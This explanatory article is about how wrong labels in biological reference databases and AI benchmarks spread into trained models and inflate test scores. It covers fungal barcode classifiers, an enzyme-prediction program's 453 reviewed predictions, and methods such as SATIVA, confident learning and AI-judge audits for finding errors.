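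The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the term for error that grows without limit, but lists at least three other uses, including a loss of variety and the amplification of earlier models' quirks. Keeping the original data can stop error from growing without limit, but the model may still be worse than one trained on the same amount of human writing.

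## What happens when an AI model is trained on a biological reference database?

When developers train a model on GenBank or UNITE, the name on each record becomes a training label. The model can learn the database's repeated mistakes along with its correct names, and a test drawn from the same database counts those mistakes as correct answers. Models also make new mistakes. When biologists checked one program's predictions for 453 little-studied bacterial proteins, they rejected 245, and at least half of these look like the program's own errors rather than copies of wrong records.

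### How fungal classifiers learn names

A survey of soil fungi can produce millions of sequences, which BLAST is slow to identify. *BarcodeMamba+* (Gao, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports about 209 milliseconds per sequence for BLAST and 8 for its trained classifier. At those speeds, a million sequences would take BLAST about 58 hours and the classifier just over two.

In *MycoAI*, Romeijn, Bernatavicius and Vu (2024) trained two models on a collection of 5.23 million sequences from UNITE and the public archives. About 80% of the sequences have a genus name, but only 7% have a species name. Later teams reused the collection for BarcodeMamba+ and BarcodeMAE+.

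Before training, the MycoAI team removed repeated copies of a sequence with the same label, sequences of very unusual length, sequences with more than 5% ambiguous bases, and groups with fewer than three sequences. None of these steps checks whether a name is right. Removing copies can give a wrong name more weight. If 50 copies of a sequence have the right name and one has a wrong name, each name appears once in the training data after this step. The same step reduces a wrong name's weight when one laboratory has deposited a misnamed sequence many times.

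BarcodeMamba+ first learns to predict the next piece of each sequence without using names, so wrong names can't affect this stage. They matter later, when the model learns to match sequences to labels. For that stage, Gao and colleagues weighted each example by one divided by the square root of the number of sequences in its group. A sequence wrongly filed under a species with four records therefore counts 50 times as much as one wrongly filed under a species with 10,000. The weighting still raised accuracy by about four percentage points on average.

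BarcodeMAE+ (Safari, Millan Arias and colleagues, 2026) learns to fill in hidden parts of a sequence and to predict whether two sequences belong to the same genus. To name a new sequence, it finds the most similar training sequence and copies its genus, as is done with BLAST, but using a learned measure of similarity. A wrong genus name can do harm both during training and when the model copies it. Correcting the record fixes the copying at once, but only retraining removes the error's effect on what the model has learned.

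Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) filtered their data more heavily for *HFTC*. From 6.5 million UNITE sequences, they removed 1.3 million with missing or ambiguous names and about 67,000 with non-standard bases. They also removed 295,000 from species hypotheses with fewer than ten sequences, partly because wrong names are more likely in small groups. They then took ten random sequences from each remaining species hypothesis, 251,630 in all. This keeps heavily sequenced species from dominating, but nobody checked the remaining names. They acknowledge that HFTC's performance depends partly on the quality of the database.

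### Tests that contain the training data

Gao and colleagues used three test sets and counted how many of the different sequences in each also appeared in the training data.

| Test set | Different sequences | Also in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Yeasts | 4,235 | 87% |
| Filamentous fungi (those that grow as threads) | 10,721 | 6.5% |
| MycoAI benchmark | 363,420 | 100% |

The MycoAI benchmark seems to be the part of the training data that has species names. Its 367,000 entries are about 7% of the 5.23 million in the training data, and they cover all 14,742 species found there. The larger version of BarcodeMamba+ matched 88.9% of the benchmark's species labels, a score that partly measures how well the model remembers labels, right or wrong. On the filamentous fungi, which Gao and colleagues consider their most reliable test, the same model scored 50.4%. Even that may be too high,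 because they left out test sequences whose group was missing from the training data, which someone identifying an unknown fungus can't do.

Safari and colleagues removed the overlap with the training data from the yeast and filamentous tests. They excluded sequences that came from the same samples as the training data or were identical to training sequences, and kept only species absent from the training labels. This left 526 of 4,247 yeast sequences. The table shows how often three models identified the genus correctly before and after these exclusions.

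| Model | Trained on | All yeast sequences | Remaining yeast sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarcodeMAE+ | Fungal ITS | 96% | 73% |
| MycoAI-BERT | Fungal ITS | 96% | 70% |
| HyenaDNA-tiny | Human genome | 91% | 35% |

HyenaDNA-tiny was trained only on human DNA, yet it scored 91% on the original test. For most yeasts, it only had to find an identical sequence in the reference collection and copy its label. On sequences without an identical match, it scored lower than an untrained version of BarcodeMAE+, which scored about 43%.

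Duplicates explain only part of the drop, because a species the model has never seen is harder to place even when its genus is familiar. BarcodeMAE+'s score on the filamentous fungi fell from 82% to 63%, although few of those sequences had exact copies in the training data. Even the lower scores may be slightly too high, because Safari and colleagues chose one training setting by checking results on the test sequences.

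### Why removing duplicates is not enough

Testing a model on sequences that weren't in its training data shows whether it can handle new sequences, but not whether the names it learned are right. HFTC's tests contain no training sequences, and the program scored 95.25% on the main test. But the test sequences come from the same UNITE species hypotheses as the training sequences, and HFTC treats each species hypothesis as a species.

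Wang and colleagues used a 0.5% setting for these clusters, so a 600-base test sequence may differ from a training sequence by only three bases. The score therefore shows that HFTC can reproduce UNITE's clusters. If a cluster has the wrong species name, HFTC can give that name to every member and still get a perfect score.

Cho and colleagues found nearly all of GenBank's *Xylodon flaviporus* records under one of two wrong names. These records show how misleading such a test could be. Suppose a developer randomly sets aside some of them for testing and trains a model on the rest. The table gives the expected score of a model that always answers with the same name. When answers are checked against GenBank's labels, this score is the share of the records filed under that name.

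| The model's answer | Expected score with GenBank's labels | Score with the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| "*Hyphodontia tropica*" | 72% | 0% |
| *Xylodon ovisporus* | 24% | 0% |
| *Xylodon flaviporus* | 3% | 100% |

The model that is always right scores lowest against GenBank's labels, so a developer who chose between the models by that score would keep one that is always wrong.

A model's test score can be too high if the test data contains the same mistakes as the training data. If 10% of the labels are wrong in the same way in both, a model that learns the labels perfectly scores 100% but is right only 90% of the time.

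This applies mainly to repeated errors, because a model has little chance of predicting a wrong name that appears only once.

### What an independent test would reveal

To expose repeated errors, someone has to identify the test fungi without relying on the database, for example by comparing specimens or cultures with type material. The yeast and filamentous sets are more independent of the database than a random sample of UNITE, because they come from separate barcoding projects. But when a project deposits its sequences in public archives, the names it gave them can also enter the training data. That probably explains why most of the yeast sequences were already in the training data.

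A model could score low on an independent test because it learned a wrong name, because the species is missing from its training data, or because the testers used a newer name for the same fungus. Only re-examining the cases where the model and the testers disagree can separate these causes. The team that studied Finnish scuttle flies did this and traced most of its failed identifications to misidentified reference specimens.

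Such a check would help with HFTC's results for the mushroom family Cortinariaceae. The program identified only 81% of the family's test sequences to species. It put many sequences from three small genera into *Cortinarius*, the much larger genus from which taxonomists had recently split them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of examples and the similarity of the sequences. Training records that still had the old genus name could produce the same pattern.

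### An enzyme program and its 453 predictions

Biologists can check a prediction about an enzyme against experiments on what the protein does. The standard label for an enzyme's function is an EC number, whose four parts run from the broad type of reaction to the exact one. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeepECtransformer, a program that predicts EC numbers from protein sequences.

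They trained the program on a random 80% of 22 million labelled sequences, used another 10% to adjust it and kept the last 10% for testing. Nearly all the sequences came from TrEMBL, the part of UniProt that software labels. In their main comparison, 97% of the EC numbers the program predicted matched UniProt's. Since software had assigned most of those labels, the 97% mainly measures agreement between programs.

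The team then ran DeepECtransformer on proteins of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* whose functions were poorly known, and it predicted EC numbers for 464 of them. Two years later, *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) examined 453 of the predictions one by one, using databases and published experiments.

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
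|---|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 | 30% |
| Less precise than UniProt's existing label | 27 | 6% |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong: the same EC number repeated for unrelated proteins | 126 | 28% |
| Wrong: confused with a related enzyme | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong for other reasons | 77 | 17% |

Most of the 136 correct predictions could have come directly from the training data. UniProt listed 121 of them with exactly the same EC number, and about 105 of those labels were already in the version Kim and colleagues used. For the other 15, UniProt listed the function but gave an incomplete EC number or none.

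Of the program's predictions, 136 were correct and 27 were less precise. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked the remaining 290 by hand, rejecting 245 (84%) and confirming three. Biologists and older software had already failed to work out what many of these proteins do, so they are unusually hard cases, and the 84% is not the program's error rate for enzymes in general. The reviewers relied mainly on published evidence, so new experiments could change some of the verdicts.

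### Inherited errors and new ones

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues did not count how many wrong predictions came from wrong training labels. The types of error give some indication.

The repeated labels look mostly like the program's own mistakes. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common group of enzymes that help bacteria sense their surroundings. None of the 12 resembles a known histidine kinase family, and researchers had already established other functions for eight of them. The program seems to have defaulted to a label that was frequent in its training data.

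The reviewers also measured how much each part of a protein had influenced the prediction. When the prediction was correct, a few positions had much more influence than the rest, and these were often known to matter for how the enzyme works. When it was wrong, hardly any did, which suggests that the program was making little use of the sequence. Correcting wrong labels in UniProt would probably not have prevented these errors, though training on more similar numbers of examples for each function might have helped.

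Other predictions conflict with what biologists know about the whole bacterium. DeepECtransformer labelled the protein YjhQ as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* doesn't produce. It also predicted that the protein YrhB does the same job as another protein, QueD. When researchers disabled the gene for QueD, the activity disappeared, so YrhB can't have been doing that job. The program works from one protein sequence at a time and has no information about the rest of the cell.

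The cause of the 42 confusions between related enzymes is harder to determine. Such enzymes often carry out the same type of reaction on different substances, so the first three parts of a predicted EC number may be right and the last part wrong. The program could have made this mistake by itself or learned it from TrEMBL, where over-specific labels of this kind were the most common error that Schnoes and colleagues found. Checking the labels on the most similar training sequences, or correcting those labels and retraining the program, could show which happened.

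### Three proteins in the laboratory

Kim and colleagues tested three of the new predictions on proteins chosen at random from those likely to dissolve well enough to study. All three carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube, but De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted only one of the three labels.

They agreed that YgfF is a glucose dehydrogenase, because an independent classification of its protein family points to the same function. They called the label for YjdM uncertain. YjdM can break down the compound phosphonoacetate, but earlier work suggested that *E. coli* doesn't use this reaction. In most other species, the gene for YjdM isn't near the genes that handle such compounds, where one would expect to find it if it worked with them.

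They rejected YciO's label as an enzyme that makes an ingredient needed to modify transfer RNA, which cells use to build proteins. Kim and colleagues found more of this activity in YciO than others had reported for a *Bacillus subtilis* enzyme with the same function. But *E. coli* has its own enzyme for the job, TsaC, and YciO worked about 20,000 times more slowly. Experiments in living cells had also shown that YciO doesn't do TsaC's job.

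YciO is the best candidate for an inherited error. The training sequence most similar to it already had the disputed label, so DeepECtransformer may have learned the mistake from UniProt. The two teams also disagree about what a label should describe. Kim and colleagues showed what YciO can do in a test tube, while de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues wanted to know what it does in the cell. An engineer looking for a useful reaction might accept the test-tube result, but it would mislead a biologist trying to explain how *E. coli* lives.

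### When the program is right and the database is wrong

DeepECtransformer has also found wrong labels. UniProt listed a protein from the alga *Botryococcus braunii* as a lactate dehydrogenase, but the program predicted malate dehydrogenase, a related enzyme that acts on a different substance. Kim and colleagues made the protein and confirmed the prediction. They report two more corrections, for proteins from other microbes, but describe no new experiment for either.

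A model can correct an isolated wrong label in its training database. If one malate dehydrogenase is mislabelled, for example, many correctly labelled ones can outweigh it. This is why some curators use machine learning to find suspicious records.

DeepECtransformer's disagreements with a database also need checking. Its predictions differed from the labels in Swiss-Prot, the hand-checked part of UniProt, for 26,140 proteins. Some of these predictions only added a second function to the existing one. Where the two conflict outright, the program is probably wrong more often than the curators, because Schnoes and colleagues found so few errors in Swiss-Prot. Kim and colleagues themselves describe the predictions as candidates for review.

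### If predictions become labels

Kim and colleagues also ran the program on 128 million proteins from 70,600 genomes and released the results. The program assigned 7.7 million of these proteins to 271 enzyme functions that had no known protein in the BRENDA database. If a database adopted those predictions as ordinary labels, it would have no older records for these functions that could outweigh any mistakes.

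In the *E. coli* review, 290 predictions needed checking by hand. If UniProt had adopted them, it would have gained three labels known to be correct and 245 that conflict with the evidence. The next model trained on UniProt could then learn those labels. If its developers also tested it on a random part of UniProt, it would gain points for agreeing with the old model, so its score could rise while its accuracy fell. This process resembles model collapse, except that the sequences are real and only the labels come from a model.

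Fungal names could go through the same cycle. A biologist might deposit a new sequence in GenBank under the name a classifier gave it, and UNITE would import the record within months. Of the 5.23 million sequences in the collection, 93% have no species name. If a classifier filled in all the missing names, its labels would outnumber the existing ones 13 to one.

Developers could break the cycle by training and testing only on labels with independent evidence, if the records showed which labels had it, but they would have far less data. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite estimates that between less than 0.5% and 15% of the proteins in UniProt have labels directly supported by experiments.

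## How are errors found, and who can correct them?

Most methods for finding wrong labels look for labels that conflict with other evidence, such as a family tree, similar records or the answers of several AI models. These methods can check far more items than people can, but they miss mistakes that nothing contradicts. Once someone has confirmed an error, GenBank usually leaves the correction to the person who submitted the record. Anyone can correct a copy of a public AI benchmark, but other researchers may keep using the uncorrected version.

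### Sequences in the wrong part of the tree

Mycologists often check a name by building an evolutionary tree and looking at where the sequence falls. Kozlov, Zhang and colleagues (2016) automated this check in a program called SATIVA, described in *Phylogeny-aware identification and correction of taxonomically mislabeled sequences*. They tested it on the 16S gene, which researchers use to identify bacteria much as they use the ITS region for fungi.

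The program SATIVA first builds a tree that follows the existing labels, so that all sequences labelled *Escherichia* start on the same branch. It then removes each sequence in turn and calculates from the DNA alone where it most probably belongs. If a sequence labelled *Escherichia* fits best among *Klebsiella*, the program adds it to a list of suspected errors.

This first round can produce false alarms. Suppose two *Escherichia* sequences are almost identical, but one is labelled *Klebsiella* and sits on the *Klebsiella* branch. When the program removes the correctly labelled sequence, its closest match is the mislabelled one, so the program suggests *Klebsiella* for it. In a second round, SATIVA removes all the suspects at once and places each one separately in the remaining tree. With the mislabelled sequence gone, the correctly labelled one returns to *Escherichia*.

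In simulated data with 5% wrong labels, SATIVA found 96.9% of the errors, and 91.7% of its flags were correct. Kozlov and colleagues also tested the RDP Classifier. When 1% of the labels were wrong, it found 97.7% of the errors, but only 12% of its flags were correct. In a database of 10,000 sequences with 100 errors, a curator would have to check about 810 flags from the RDP Classifier, or about 105 from SATIVA, to find nearly all the errors.

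SATIVA flagged between 0.27% and 2.52% of the sequences from known type strains in four bacterial databases. These rates don't show which database is most accurate. Greengenes had the lowest rate, but its classification was already based on a tree, and 29% of its sequences in the test had no genus label to check. LTP, which had the highest rate, follows the official classification even where the 16S tree contradicts it.

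The simulations included at most 5% wrong labels. The method uses the labels to build the tree, so most of them need to be right. If nearly all the sequences of a fungus share one wrong name, as with *Xylodon flaviporus*, they will group together in the tree and show no conflict.

*FunVIP* describes a similar program for fungi, which found 113 conflicts among database records of *Fuscoporia*. Most came from old names, spelling variants, repeated sequencing or uploading mistakes, rather than from mistaking one fungus for another.

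A conflict between labels also may not show which one is wrong. When Leray and colleagues examined mixed clusters of animal sequences, they could identify the wrong label in only 65% of the clusters.

Re-examining the voucher, the preserved specimen that a DNA sequence came from, can settle whether a plant was misidentified. In *DNA barcoding evaluation and implications for phylogenetic relationships in Lauraceae from China*, some plants of the laurel family grouped with other species in the DNA-based tree. The researchers re-examined the vouchers and concluded that their expert had misidentified 44 plants (10.8%), assigning 34 of them to the wrong genus.

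*Figures of merit and statistics for detecting faulty species identification* likewise gives a reason not to assume that every expert name is correct. It compared expert and GenBank names among 416 sequences of coral fungi and their relatives by checking how often a sequence's closest matches had the same name. The GenBank names were not significantly worse on this measure (*p* = 0.213), but the test could have missed a modest difference, and matching names can still be wrong.

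### Automating the curation of fish barcodes

Fontes, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Machine Learning for the Curation of DNA Barcode Reference Libraries*, tested whether a program could reproduce curators' decisions about conflicting names. They used 52,207 records from 1,138 clusters in BOLD, the animal barcode database. Each cluster contained more than one name. Most of the records were of marine fish from the eastern Atlantic and nearby seas.

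Team members first sorted every record by hand as "supported" or "inconclusive". They considered how common the name was in its cluster, how many people had identified the species, how many institutions held specimens, and whether two conflicting names were synonyms. One cluster held 411 records of Atlantic mackerel, identified by 13 people, and two of chub mackerel with no named identifier. The team marked the Atlantic mackerel records as supported and the chub mackerel records as inconclusive.

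They then gave similar information to four automated methods. They tested the three trained models on whole clusters that had been kept out of training.

| Method | Agreement with the curators |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 92.1% |
| Neural network | 91.7% |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 91.4% |
| Rule: accept a name if at least 80% of the cluster has it | 90.9% |

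The simple rule also accepted synonyms and rejected vague names. It did almost as well as the trained models, but the team had tried nine thresholds on the same records and picked the best one, 80%. Agreement fell to 80.4% with a threshold of 95%.

These figures don't measure how many fish were correctly named, because nobody re-examined the specimens. The curators and the programs relied on much the same information, and the share of the cluster with a given name had by far the most influence on XGBoost's decisions.

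The programs tended to fail when the size of the majority was misleading. In one cluster, 86.9% of the records were named spiny dogfish, *Squalus acanthias*, and the rest were named as its look-alike, *S. suckleyi*. The curators marked all the records as inconclusive because five people at eight institutions had also supported the rarer name. All three trained models accepted the majority name. In another cluster, the models rejected 46 viperfish records that 15 people had identified, because 85 vaguely named records outnumbered them.

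Logistic regression accepted roughly 2,700 of the records that the curators had found inconclusive, or about 10%. Accepted records are less likely to be checked again, so the team recommends using the programs to decide what experts should look at first, not to replace the experts.

### Confident learning

AI researchers can search for wrong labels with confident learning, a method for data sorted into fixed classes (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, *Confident Learning*, 2019). For example, they could use it to check a dataset of 600 photographs labelled "true chanterelle" and 400 labelled "false chanterelle".

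The first step is to divide the photographs into groups. A model is trained on all but one group, then estimates the probability that each photograph in the remaining group belongs to each class. This is repeated for every group, so the prediction for each photograph comes from a model that was not trained on its label.

The second step sets a threshold for each class:

threshold = average probability of the class among the items labelled with it

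Suppose the thresholds are 85% for true chanterelles and 80% for false ones. If a photograph labelled "true chanterelle" has a 90% probability of showing a false one, it passes the 80% threshold and counts as a probable error. If the probability is 60%, the photograph passes neither threshold and isn't counted. With more classes, an item may pass several thresholds, and it then counts towards the most probable class.

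The third step is to count the results (the numbers here are invented).

| Label in the dataset | Probably a true chanterelle | Probably a false chanterelle | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chanterelle (600) | 450 | 50 | 100 |
| False chanterelle (400) | 20 | 300 | 80 |

The 50 and the 20 are the suspects. To estimate the total number of errors, the method scales each row up to include the photographs it didn't count:

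600 × 50 ÷ 500 = 60

400 × 20 ÷ 320 = 25

The estimated error rate is therefore 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%. Separate thresholds for each class help when a model tends to give one class lower probabilities than another. A single cut-off of 50% would flag many photographs just because the model gave no class a high probability.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is partly realistic, since people confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. But a blurred photograph is more likely than a sharp one to mislead both the annotator and the model, so people still need to check the labels the method flags. Northcutt and colleagues paid workers to do this in their audit of ten test sets.

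A large number of estimated label errors may also be a sign of badly designed classes. Confident learning estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet were labelled "projectile", which is correct but less specific.

If annotators had labelled most false chanterelles as true ones, the model would learn the mistake and flag few of those labels. Confident learning also works poorly on most answer keys, because "B" means something different in every multiple-choice question. Benchmark auditors therefore look at how models answer each question, or use a model to check the key.

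### Using AI models as auditors

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested AI models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks and had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 612 of the answers. The audit covered all 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, all 107 that twelve models had missed, and, as a control, 60 random questions that all twelve had answered correctly.

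The auditor saw the questions in shuffled order, without being told which group each one came from or how the models had answered. It chose its own answer before rating the published key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined the 136 questions the auditor had flagged and agreed that 125 were faulty.

| Group | Questions | Faults upheld | Wrong or outdated key | Second valid answer or unclear question |
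|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 19 | 46 |
| All twelve models solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 125 answer keys were plainly wrong, and three were outdated. The other 100 questions were unclear or flawed, or had another answer that was just as defensible. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the ranking only for two models that had been tied.

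*Jais 3* (2026), a paper on Arabic language models, describes an audit of 15 sets of Arabic benchmark questions, 69,168 items in all. The team first collected every item that at least one of several strong models had answered incorrectly. Three AI judges from different companies (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) then reviewed each of these items with its stored answer. The team removed an item only if all three judges found a serious fault.

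This removed 3,634 items (5.3%), including 18.2% of the medical benchmark MedAraBench. For about half of the removed items, at least two judges blamed a wrong answer key. One key gave NATO 15 members instead of 32. Another gave 130 as the number of letters a child writes when copying the alphabet several times. That is correct for the 26 letters of the English alphabet, but an Arabic reader would use 28 letters and get 140.

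Scores on MedAraBench rose by an average of 9.3 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the judges, gained the most, at 14.3 points, but some strong models that were not judges gained almost 14. The rise doesn't show that the judges were right, because removing questions that a model missed raises its score even if the answer keys were correct. For example, a model that scores 70% would rise to 85% if an audit removed 18% of the questions and the model had missed all of them.

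### Mistakes that every model shares

Suppose a benchmark's answer key wrongly places the false chanterelle in Cantharellales, and every model makes the same mistake. They are all marked correct, so an audit that reviews only missed questions would miss the error. A model may also match a wrong key because it memorised the published answer. The Jais team acknowledges that its audit can't detect faults in questions that all the selected models "answered correctly".

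Two other methods also miss wrong answer keys that models accept. Land and Bikel's response-curve test flags keys that strong models tend to reject, and *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looks for questions about pictures where every model's answer contradicts the key.

A random sample of the questions that all models "solved" gives some idea of what an audit has missed. Nananukul and Kejriwal's auditor found no faults in its sample of 60. If 5% of all such questions had faults that it could recognise, the chance of finding none in the sample would be:

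0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%

The error rate is therefore unlikely to be much above 5%, but 5% of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models solved would still be about 70 faulty questions. A sample of 300 with no faulty questions would have lowered the upper limit to about 1%, or 14 questions.

The audit left out another 1,076 questions, on which the four leading models agreed but only some of the twelve models matched the answer key. These could include questions with a wrong key that a weaker model happened to match but none of the four leading models did.

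*BioEVAL* (2026) describes an audit in which human experts reviewed the bioengineering questions that either hardly any or nearly all of 21 models had answered correctly. They removed two of the benchmark's 380 questions and sent 19 back for revision. Experts can notice a mistake that all the models share, but these reviewers belonged to the consortium that wrote the benchmark, and some may have known who wrote which questions.

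### Do AI auditors make the same mistakes as the models they check?

In the medical audit, all twelve models missed 94 questions on which at least eight of them chose the same other answer. The second reviewer agreed that 59 of these questions were faulty, and in 45 cases it chose the same answer as the models. The models may have been right, or they and the reviewer may have learned the same mistake from similar web pages. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not ask clinicians to decide, so they released the questions for review rather than calling them confirmed errors.

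Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly rejects 10% of sound keys. All three will reject the same sound key 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that asking a judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. The Jais team used models from three companies, which should reduce this problem, but those models may have learned from many of the same sources.

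Requiring all three judges to agree also lets more faults through. If each judge independently recognises 80% of faulty keys, all three will recognise only 51% of them.

AI judges are better at comparing an answer with a trusted key than at deciding whether the key is right. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that judges separated right answers from wrong ones far more clearly when they were given the correct answer. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, a veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts by an AI judge that compared models' answers with the key. This is good evidence that the judge can grade answers against a key, but not that an AI auditor can find errors in the key.

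Two small medical audits show what can go wrong without such a key. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician found factual errors in six of 60 AI-written training items, and two AI judges each caught only three of the six. A broader screen with one of the judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, caught nine of the ten items the clinician had rejected but also flagged 17 of the 50 the clinician had accepted.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) re-examined 606 claims that an AI verifier had rejected. The verifier had wrongly rejected 235 of them (39%), which were consistent with the guidelines. Only 284 contradicted the guidelines. The rest relied on another source or a different edition.

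Human reviewers check an answer key best when they answer the questions before seeing it. *HEART-Bench* (2026) describes such a check for a benchmark about what a particular character would most likely do, where agreement between people is almost the only evidence that an answer is right. Three experts who had not helped build the benchmark answered 176 sampled questions. All three chose the key's answer for 157 of them, and a fourth expert upheld the key for the other 19.

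The Jais team asked Arabic speakers to review a random sample of the removed items. Their review can reveal valid questions that the judges rejected, but finding faulty questions that the judges missed would also require a sample of the remaining items.

### Who can check a label, and who can change it?

| | GenBank and UNITE | AI benchmarks | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Sequence submitters, with later names from UNITE users | Question writers, old exams, paid workers and AI models | Mostly unlabelled, with language or source tags added by programs |
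| Evidence in a dispute | Voucher, type specimen and DNA | Proof, recalculation, documents or expert opinion | Other documents or speakers of the language |
| Qualified checkers | Few for most groups of fungi | Many for school mathematics, few for specialist subjects | Enough only for samples |
| Who can change the record | The submitter in GenBank, any registered user in UNITE | The publisher, though others can correct copies | The developer |
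| Record of versions | Permanent accession numbers in GenBank, numbered releases in UNITE | Numbered for some benchmarks, unclear for many copies | Often undisclosed |
| Access for outsiders | Public | Public or partly secret | Often secret |
| Reach of corrections | New searches, but not old papers or downloads | Only people who switch to the new version | Only models trained afterwards |

The right to change a name doesn't help much if nobody knows which names are wrong. Kozlov and colleagues note that even in UNITE, most of the work is finding the faulty sequences and working out the right names. A new tool from the Biodiversity Genomics Europe project lets experts review BOLD records, revise names and document their reasons. Fontes and colleagues point out that these decisions could also be used to train later programs. But adding records can merge or split BOLD's clusters, so experts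 may have to recheck clusters they have already curated.

Some benchmark publishers keep their answer keys secret so that models can't memorise them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the keys. Nananukul and Kejriwal had to use a public part of MedMCQA, one of the four medical benchmarks, because its official test answers are secret. A mycologist can at least compare any public GenBank sequence with others, even if its specimen is missing.

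Licences can also limit what outsiders share. The Jais team released its cleaned benchmarks and records of the removed items, with the judges' reasons. For five benchmarks with restricted access or no stated licence, it left the questions and options out of those records, so anyone checking the decisions needs the original benchmark.

Corrections can't always be copied from one language version of a dataset to another. In English, the GSM8K problem about two neighbours eating apples has a stored answer of 150 instead of 240. The Jais audit found what appears to be the same problem in Arabic, also with the answer 150. In the Arabic wording, the two people eat four apples a day between them, so the correct answer is 120, and copying the English correction of 240 would still leave the answer wrong.

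### Are AI data easier to audit than fungal names?

Reviewers can usually check a mathematical answer by solving the problem again, without finding a specimen, and several people or programs can do this independently. This helped Epoch AI correct FrontierMath, although its earlier human reviewers had missed many errors. But a calculation or proof can't fix an ambiguous question. In the apple problem, the arithmetic is trivial once the reader knows whether each person eats four apples or the group shares four.

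The advantage is much smaller for expert science questions. An AI auditor can quickly list suspicious medical questions, while Hofstetter and colleagues needed nearly two months to check about 20 fungal names. But 100 of the 125 questions on the medical list had no plainly wrong or outdated answer key. Deciding whether a second treatment is equally defensible may require several clinicians, and they may still disagree. The identity of a fungus can be easier to settle when there is a good voucher and a sequenced type specimen, although many GenBank records lack a voucher.

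Pretraining text is harder to audit in full than either. The models that the Jais team adapted were trained on up to 22 trillion tokens. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 140,000 years to finish that much text, even without checking whether any of it was true.

Developers can estimate an error rate by checking a sample, but this doesn't identify the errors in the rest of the data. The estimate may also be rough. The clinician who found factual errors in 10% of 60 training items could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 5% and 20%. Automatic filters check the whole corpus but misclassify some of it. The Jais team found that rules designed for English web pages discarded large amounts of valid Arabic.
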